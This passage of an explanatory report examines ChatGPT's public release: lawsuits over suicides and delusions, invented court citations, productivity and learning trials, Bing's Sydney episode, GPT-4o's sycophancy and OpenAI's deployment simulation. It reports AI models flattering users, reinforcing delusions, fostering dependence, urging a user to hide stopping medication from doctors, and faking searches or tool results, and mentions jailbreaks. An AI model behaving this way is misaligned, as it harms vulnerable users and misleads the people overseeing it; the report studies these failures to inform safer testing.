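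*Raine* is still pending. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) concerned joining it with similar suits under one judge. Of the eight suits described in the plaintiffs' motion, five involved deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The other three concerned people who survived delusions. Tech Justice Law, which helped to file seven of the suits, said that the survivors' losses included involuntary commitment to hospital, damaged careers and debt. By August 2026 the judge had approved a team of lawyers to lead the coordinated cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

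The number of suits is growing quickly. In July 2026, the California litigation included about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). More suits followed in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

Some of the suits concern harm to people other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Lawyers for the two estates allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case go ahead alongside the one brought for his mother, deciding only that the two suits were different enough to run in parallel (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Another 30 suits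 followed in September over a school shooting in Canada (Field, *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss claims over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not allow them (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

In another suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped her stop her seizure medication without a doctor's approval and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it had since discontinued. OpenAI withdrew that model, GPT-4o, from its consumer app the day after she died.

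In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. Their main claim is that the company told the public its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). If these cases go far enough, OpenAI will have to hand over internal documents, which could show what it knew about harm to users and when.

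A complaint presents one side, but these cases include a long record of what one person and the model wrote to each other, which most evidence about chatbots lacks. Such a record can show that a model responded badly to a person in danger, but it is much harder to tell from it what the person would have done without the model.

The number of lawsuits is even weaker evidence of ChatGPT's overall effect. More than 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or about nine in every 100,000. At that rate, there would be about 70,000 suicides a year among 800 million people even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them. The figure for ChatGPT's users may be quite different, since they are not a random sample of the world. But if the chatbot raised or lowered their suicide rate by 5%, the difference would be about 3,500 deaths a year, which is too small to detect from a few dozen lawsuits.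 Court records include deaths that families blame on a chatbot, but not cases in which someone decided to call a helpline after talking to one.

### Invented court citations

Invented legal citations are a less serious harm, and court decisions provide a much better count of them. In June 2023 a federal judge imposed a $5,000 fine on the New York lawyers who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, now tracks similar decisions around the world in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database.

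Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that Charlotin had found an estimated 712 decisions by the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal technology company.

The database covers every AI tool, so ChatGPT accounts for only part of the total. It also includes only cases that a court noticed and wrote about, so the real number of false citations is probably higher. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. Nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI, so the error rate can't be calculated from the count.

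Many specialised legal products search a library of real cases before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. They still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

The harm falls partly on people who never chose to use the tool. A client can lose credibility with the court because her lawyer's brief cites invented cases, the other side has to pay someone to look for them, and judges have complained that they distract from the dispute. This harm is easy to count because anyone can look up a citation and courts publish their decisions. A false answer about a medicine or a tax rule usually leaves no public record. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, but no comparable database exists for the mistakes they act on.

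### How much people gain

The simplest evidence of benefit is that people keep coming back, including ChatGPT's earliest users. Chatterji and colleagues found that by 2025 more than 70% of consumer messages were unrelated to paid work, so productivity statistics don't cover most of what people use ChatGPT for. They also used a program to classify users' responses to the model's answers, and it labeled several times as many responses satisfied as dissatisfied.

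User satisfaction is a weak measure of benefit. People can be pleased with a wrong answer they never check, and Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that people prefer a model that flatters them. Heavy use is ambiguous too, since it could mean the chatbot is useful or the user has become dependent on it.

Economists estimate the value of free products by asking how much money people would accept to go without them. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI in the United States. In a survey from late 2024, users wanted an average of $98 to give up these tools for a month. Across about 82 million users, this comes to roughly $97 billion a year. Collis and Brynjolfsson call this consumer surplus, the value people receive beyond what they pay.

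Even if the true figure is half as large, millions of people would miss these tools. But the estimate covers all generative AI, not only ChatGPT, and it counts compulsion as a benefit, because a user dependent on a chatbot would ask for a lot of money to give it up. It also assumes that everyone else keeps access, but a student may want ChatGPT mainly because her classmates have it and might be just as happy if none of them did. The figure also doesn't subtract harm to others, such as the time a judge spends looking for invented cases.

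Trials of work tasks give firmer evidence, but on narrower questions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave short writing tasks to 453 professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work about 18% higher. The gain is large and the comparison is sound, but the tasks were self-contained and took less than an hour, so the result doesn't show how much more a company produces when all its staff use the chatbot for a year.

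*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer support agents in their ordinary work as their company gradually gave them an assistant based on GPT-3. Some agents received the assistant earlier than others, so the researchers could compare agents with and without it. Those with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved most. The company learned how useful the assistant was while limiting access to its own staff.

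The evidence is less encouraging in education, one of the most common uses of ChatGPT. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and others with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48%, but when they later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had used neither version. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the loss in the exam.

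Students using the ordinary chatbot would have had good reason to think it was helping, because their practice scores went up and only the exam showed that they were learning less. The harm depended on the chatbot's design, since both versions used the same underlying model. But the trial covered only one subject in one school, and students elsewhere may use chatbots more wisely once their teachers have adapted.

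These results make it hard to claim that ChatGPT brought little benefit. It saved people time on many tasks and probably helped less experienced workers most. But the trials covered an hour of writing or a few lessons, while the most serious alleged harms developed over months of private conversation. There is no common scale for comparing time saved on a report with a worsening delusion, and the benefits and harms mostly fell on different people.

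### The missing comparison group

To know what ChatGPT did to its users, researchers would have to compare their lives with what would have happened without it. They can observe only one of these for each person. If they compare users with non-users instead, the difference between the groups has two parts:

observed difference = effect of ChatGPT on its users + difference that would have existed anyway

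If ChatGPT users are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have been more likely to sign up. Surveys can adjust for differences that were measured, such as age and income, but not for others. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the product, so the last term in the equation is close to zero on average.

At the launch, OpenAI could have put people on a waiting list, as it had for DALL·E 2, then admitted them in random order and questioned those still waiting as a comparison group. Even a few weeks' delay would have shown some early effects. But OpenAI did not measure its users' mental health or skills beforehand.

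When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in the spring of 2023, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers there with programmers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy started using tools that evade online blocks. The study gives some evidence that programmers had come to rely on ChatGPT within four months of its release. But losing a tool is different from never having had it, and the block was too short and too easy to avoid to show much about slower effects.

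Researchers can still run trials with new users or pay existing ones to stop for a while. Such trials could measure how a year's use affects loneliness or how a new model affects learning. They can't show what the first users were like before November 2022 or isolate effects that reach everyone. A student who never opens ChatGPT may still sit different exams, get different homework and compete with classmates who use it. Someone who was 13 when ChatGPT launched has now spent most of secondary school in these conditions, and no similar group of teenagers grew up in the same years without them.

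## What did developers learn from public use?

Developers learned quickly about faults that users disliked and could see within one conversation, but much more slowly about faults that users enjoyed. The clearest example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' approval, flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. In this case and two earlier ones, a few employees or early users noticed the problem before most of the public did.

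### What people did with GPT-3

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in 2020, it prepared mainly to guard against influence operations, which are organised campaigns that use misleading content to sway public opinion. Later it worried that people would use Codex, a related model that writes computer code, to produce malware. In its March 2022 review, OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some tried to generate spam promoting dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be.

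After its pilot study of longer outputs, OpenAI also began to suspect that propagandists could do more harm with short posts than with long articles, because short posts could draw attention to existing misleading content.

OpenAI also learned from real use that academic benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, missed many of the faults it saw in practice. Some were too narrow, measuring only, for example, whether a model linked certain jobs to men or women. Others labeled every kind of offensive text "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, which don't show what a model writes when it can write anything. Few covered erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be correlated with misuse. The company built its own measures of toxicity, along with classifiers that sort text into categories such as hate speech and self-harm. It then used the classifiers to remove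 such material from the training data of later models.

A tester could easily have got GPT-3 to write an advertisement for a fake cure, but OpenAI could learn only from users how many people wanted one. It learned this, however, from outside developers who had to pass a review before releasing their products, and it studied longer outputs with only a small number of customers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had responded more slowly to types of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

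Users also found abilities that OpenAI had missed. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research before co-founding Anthropic, said at a conference in February 2023 that OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could make websites in JavaScript. He said a developer had to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do, according to The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. The GPT-3 example suggests that fewer people can be enough, since only tens of thousands of developers were using the model by March 2021. Amodei also worried that a developer could unknowingly make a model that was very good at cyberattacks.

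### An early warning about dependence

Replika, an app for creating an artificial friend, was one of OpenAI's customers in 2020. Its use boomed during the pandemic, and many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company reacted.

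Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some employees thought supplying Replika was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

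In this case, limited release worked as OpenAI said it should. It exposed a problem among one customer's users, and an employee confirmed the danger with her own tests. But OpenAI's ban covered erotic content, not emotional dependence, which can develop without such content. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT the next year, it announced no study of dependence. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

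### Bing's long conversations

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft demonstrated a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, and opened it to a limited group of users. Within days, two well-known technology columnists published accounts of unsettling conversations with it. The chatbot told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Roose concluded that it was "not ready for human contact", as quoted in Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023).

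Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, said that the chatbot could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions. The likely reasons were that a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft also reported that 71% of users' ratings of Bing's answers were positive. That figure did not reveal the problem, because a rare fault in long sessions has little effect on an average over many short exchanges.

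Microsoft first responded by limiting the length of conversations, which kept users away from the conditions in which the fault appeared but did not fix the model. In a later post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, the company announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day for each user, counting a question and its reply as one turn. It said that most people found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

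Users asked for longer conversations, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 a day (Microsoft, *The new Bing and Edge*). It also added a choice of tones and said it had made some replies less defensive or adversarial. By 25 March it allowed 20 turns per session and 200 a day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). The new session limit was above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first seen trouble, so by then the company was presumably relying on its other changes.

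Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, another Microsoft executive, also said that laboratory testing had limits. But a small public test appears to have already revealed the fault. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that a user in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, more than two months before the demonstration. The user said that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude and told him that nobody would believe him if he reported it.

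Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing a chatbot called Sydney in India in late 2020. It said the earlier versions had helped inform its work on Bing. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who drew attention to the complaint, wrote that the support representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. If the complaint was genuine, Microsoft had the evidence before the launch, but the person who received it could not interpret it.

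OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to slow down, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn’t ready* adds that one of OpenAI's main concerns was that the chatbot might give inaccurate or unhinged answers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the company had done a lot of work to build a "safety harness" before the launch. But Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said in a radio report carried by LAist that this was not a responsible way to release a product that would interact with so many people.

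A single tester could have found the fault by talking to the chatbot for two hours, as Roose did. But because Microsoft limited the preview, far fewer people encountered Sydney than would have after a full launch.

Users also search for jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Red teams look for them before a release, but the public brings far more people, languages and ideas to the search. A developer can often block a particular jailbreak soon after someone posts it, although variations may still work. However, the post also shows the jailbreak to people who want to misuse the model.

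### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model praised users extravagantly, and when one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that, more seriously, the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

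OpenAI updated GPT-4o much as it had trained InstructGPT, but it now scored each answer by combining several rewards, for such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

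A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the total score is

total = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user feedback

where w is the weight on user feedback. An honest answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from users, and a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If w rises to 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The balance tips when w passes one-third. Neither reward has changed, and a developer who looked at each separately would see nothing wrong, but training now pushes the model towards flattery.

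OpenAI had tested several changes individually before combining them, and each had seemed beneficial. The changes included the new reward, fresher data and better use of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The company said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a user known as Pliny had published what he said were the versions from before and after the withdrawal. The earlier one included an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The later one included an instruction to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the text is genuine, OpenAI was instructing its model to match users' tone, which Microsoft had named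 two years earlier as a cause of Bing's bad behaviour.

### Why the checks failed

OpenAI checked the update in three main ways before releasing it. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to different versions of a product, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Experienced employees also talked to the model informally, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said the model felt slightly off.

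None of the automated tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch decision. Its leaders therefore had to choose between good figures and a few employees' impressions, and they chose the figures. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the figures outweigh the human checks.

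Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more detailed account of this decision. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and chose a handful for A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of the best performer, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it the next day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users.

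The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, while three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both may be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal test, but in that case the formal process missed the most important thing its testers had noticed.

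Some testers did find this fault, and an automated test could have checked for it too, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "hadn't run the right tests". A larger A/B test would probably only have made OpenAI more confident in the same misleading result, because the small trial had apparently measured correctly whether people liked the answers.

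### A four-day correction and a longer problem

By the weekend users were complaining publicly, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the restored version, a March update known as GG. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August. OpenAI soon brought the old model back for paying subscribers, then retired it in February 2026, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills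 the AI model users loved too much* describes.

OpenAI dealt with the obvious flattery in days but left a milder form in its main product for more than three months. Users soon complained about absurd praise, but those who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had were less likely to report a fault. In March 2025, some of them wrote to Altman and other leaders about their extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, and Altman asked colleagues to investigate.

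OpenAI might have found more such people in its own records, but its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company had learned from GPT-3 that searching for expected misuse can miss what users are actually doing, but three years later its investigators had a similar blind spot. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT.

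### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI published two explanations of the failure. The shorter one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, and the longer one set out changes to the company's process. Together they contained these main promises:

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before a launch | Done. OpenAI reported sycophancy results for GPT-5 in August 2025. |
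| Let faults in behaviour block a launch | Partly visible. OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and responses to psychosis and mania to its safety review. |
| Improve automated tests and A/B tests | Done at least in part. OpenAI measured sycophancy during early A/B tests of GPT-5. |
| Give more weight to employees' hands-on judgement | Outsiders cannot easily check this. |
| Let volunteers try some updates before launch | Unclear. |
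| Announce small updates and explain their known limitations | Done at least in part. In October 2025 OpenAI published safety results for an update to GPT-5. |
| Let users choose among several personalities | Done by late 2025. |

The most urgent test was for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the new models a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might provoke flattery. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the company's scores, where lower is better, as 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

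OpenAI also replaced some of its older safety tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, which reported the model's test results, said that recent models scored almost perfectly on the company's standard test of forbidden content, so the test no longer showed small changes in safety. The company built a harder test from conversations representative of real use. It has since developed deployment simulation, which replays past conversations through an unreleased model to predict how often the model will misbehave.

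The promise about blocking launches is harder to assess. The system card for GPT-5.1, a later model, says that OpenAI added the tests for emotional reliance and mental health to its pre-release safety review, but this does not show what score would stop a launch. OpenAI did delay GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, but not because of flattery or emotional reliance.

OpenAI did explain at least one smaller change, the October 2025 update to its default model. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the 15 August version with the one that replaced it on 3 October, but OpenAI published the comparison after people had started using the new version.

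Outside researchers have found improvements too. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These results are more persuasive than OpenAI's own because the company did not choose the tests.

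Better scores may still overstate the improvement. *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that reducing obvious flattery is a large gain, but warns that training against detectable flattery may produce a subtler kind that people don't notice. In *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a TechRadar journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed with only part of the claim. When she said that social media had made people lonelier, it answered "Broadly, yes". That might be mild flattery, or ChatGPT might have judged the second claim to be better supported. Subtle sycophancy is hard to measure for the same reason in any test where the right answer is open to dispute.

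### Did release reveal the fault or cause it?

OpenAI presents the episode partly as evidence that developers learn by releasing models. Its tests missed a fault that the public noticed almost at once, and the company corrected it and added a test it should have had already. OpenAI argues that its tests will never catch everything, and that real use especially helps to reveal subtle problems such as a change of tone.

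But public use had also helped to produce the fault. The new reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI chose to release HH after users preferred it in the A/B test. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of choices users made between slightly different answers. Each of these methods measures whether people like what they read. A flattering model can do well on all of them, so using several together gave less protection than it seemed to. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, as writing that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

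The thumbs reward cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI introduced it with the April update and the March version was already too flattering. Hired contractors can also reward agreement, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how models can exploit quirks in the people who judge them instead of giving better answers. Adler told Fortune that the problem was a side effect of how developers train models to be helpful and controllable, and that nobody could yet fully solve it.

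The mass release added a commercial reason to value approval. In early 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, OpenAI hired a company to measure how often people used it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial at the time because researchers had previously cared whether a demonstration was impressive, not whether people came back to it. OpenAI's defence is that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That is surely true of many of them, but a high return rate could also mean that people have come to depend on it.

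Release therefore deserves only limited credit for the discovery. The public complaints persuaded OpenAI to act when its own employees' warning had not. But they concerned an extreme version of a fault that the company's use of feedback had encouraged, and OpenAI did not respond by immediately removing the milder version. The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. One goal in the memo linked to his message was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

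### Did the lessons reach other companies?

Some developers published enough for others to learn from their mistakes. OpenAI wrote its 2022 review of GPT-3 partly to help other companies, and Microsoft explained Bing's problems within about a week of the demonstration. Willison compared OpenAI's longer account of the GPT-4o update to a good report on a service outage, which software companies write to help engineers avoid repeating a failure.

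Companies did not always apply the lessons that others had published. Anthropic had a sycophancy test in 2022, but OpenAI's launch process did not include one until 2025. The Bing episode led OpenAI staff to discuss how chatbots might manipulate people. Yet in August 2025, two and a half years after Microsoft had warned about very long conversations, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in them. When psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested GPT-5 that October, they found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems but still unable to detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

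Other developers have started to look for similar faults in their products, as Anthropic did in its study of conversations with Claude. Researchers cited by The Decoder say that sycophancy affects all chatbots to some extent. Experts told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that delusions linked to AI remained a problem across the industry. Even after a rival's mistake becomes public, companies still have a reason to make their chatbots pleasant to talk to, because they compete for the same users.

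OpenAI's account also left out the weight of the new reward, the results of the A/B test and the share of answers that were sycophantic. A competitor could learn from it that training on users' approval is risky, but not how much of that training is too much.

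## Could the same lessons have been learned with fewer people exposed?

OpenAI could probably have found most of ChatGPT's common faults with tens of thousands of volunteers instead of tens of millions of users. Rare faults take many more conversations to find, and some effects on people take months to appear, however many people take part. OpenAI has since developed a way to predict some of a new model's faults before anyone uses it, but the method needs many conversations with earlier models.

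### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a fault occurs independently in each conversation with probability p. The probability of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rare fault, this reaches 95% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a developer needs about 30,000 conversations to have a good chance of seeing it. A thousand people could supply them in a month by having one conversation a day. The four-week trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects had nearly that many participants.

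A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations takes about 30 million conversations to detect reliably. Such a fault still matters, because it would occur about 80 times a week if 800 million people each had one conversation a week. Thirty million conversations is far more than an ordinary trial would produce, but a million people could have that many in a month if each had one a day. OpenAI admitted more than a million people to its DALL·E 2 beta before it dropped the waitlist.

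Seeing a fault once is often not enough, because a single odd reply looks like an accident. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a stricter standard at OpenAI. They assumed that their automated audit would reliably recognise a new kind of misbehaviour once it had appeared 10 times in the sample. They also allowed for up to 10 new kinds and accepted a 5% risk that any of them would appear too seldom. By this standard, a sample of about 700,000 conversations could rule out only new kinds that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies. That works out at 20/p instead of 3/p:

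| How often the fault occurs | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Conversations needed by the stricter standard | Cases per 800 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 200,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 20 million | 800 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 200 million | 80 |

Comparing two models also takes more data. A developer needs about 235,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fault's rate has risen from 10 to 20 per 100,000 conversations.

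These figures are too optimistic when a fault depends on the user. To find a harm that affects one user in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 people, however many conversations each has. Harms that develop slowly also take longer to find. A thousand people who use a chatbot for six months will reveal more about a dependence that takes six months to develop than a million people who use it for a week.

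Testers can also estimate the probability that the next conversation will show a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once by the number of conversations tested. If 1,000 test conversations contain five such kinds, the probability is roughly 0.5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses this method as a baseline for a newer technique. The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. In that paper's experiments, a language model put two failures in the same group if the same concrete fix could detect or prevent both. The method cannot identify the missing failures, but it can show a developer that a trial was too small.

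### Replaying conversations through an unreleased model

OpenAI's deployment simulation works in five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with a released model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
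4. Another model grades each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Bad answers at this stage reach no user, because OpenAI doesn't show the new replies to the people whose conversations it replays. The replayed conversations also include ordinary requests that a tester might not think of, which partly solves the problem of designing a test for a product with no defined use.

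Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information first. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's use. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to invented web search results.

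### How good the forecasts were

The simplest test was whether OpenAI could predict if a fault would become more or less common. The team compared simulation with the "challenging prompts" test that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. That test consists of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the older test did so in 54%.

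Those percentages come from only 13 cases. Simulation got 12 right, and the older test got 7 right. Three of the older test's six misses were ties on extremism, where it found no violations by any model and so predicted no change. Simulation's one miss was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, which rose by about two-thirds when simulation had predicted a fall. Without the 1.5-times threshold, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

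Simulation can also predict how often a fault will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a forecast for a fault with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 15 or 7. The post adds that the largest errors can be roughly 10 times larger. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how much the quality varied:

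| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
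| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of invented tool results tripled, almost exactly as OpenAI had forecast. The forecasts for emotional reliance and delusions, the faults that most resemble the serious harms users have alleged, were among the less useful ones. Both forecasts were slightly below the previous model's rate, so a developer who relied on them would have expected no deterioration, but the actual rate of emotional reliance was three times the forecast.

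"Calculator hacking" is a fault in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour known to the researchers in ChatGPT traffic across these models. Their audit later found the fault in a simulation of GPT-5.1, so they concluded that the audit would have caught it before release. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the fault was fairly common and they already knew about it. They also underestimated its rate in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21.

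Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. The team tested this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, and the rates still differed from those in real use. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed one likely cause, the simulation's use of different software from the public product to generate replies.

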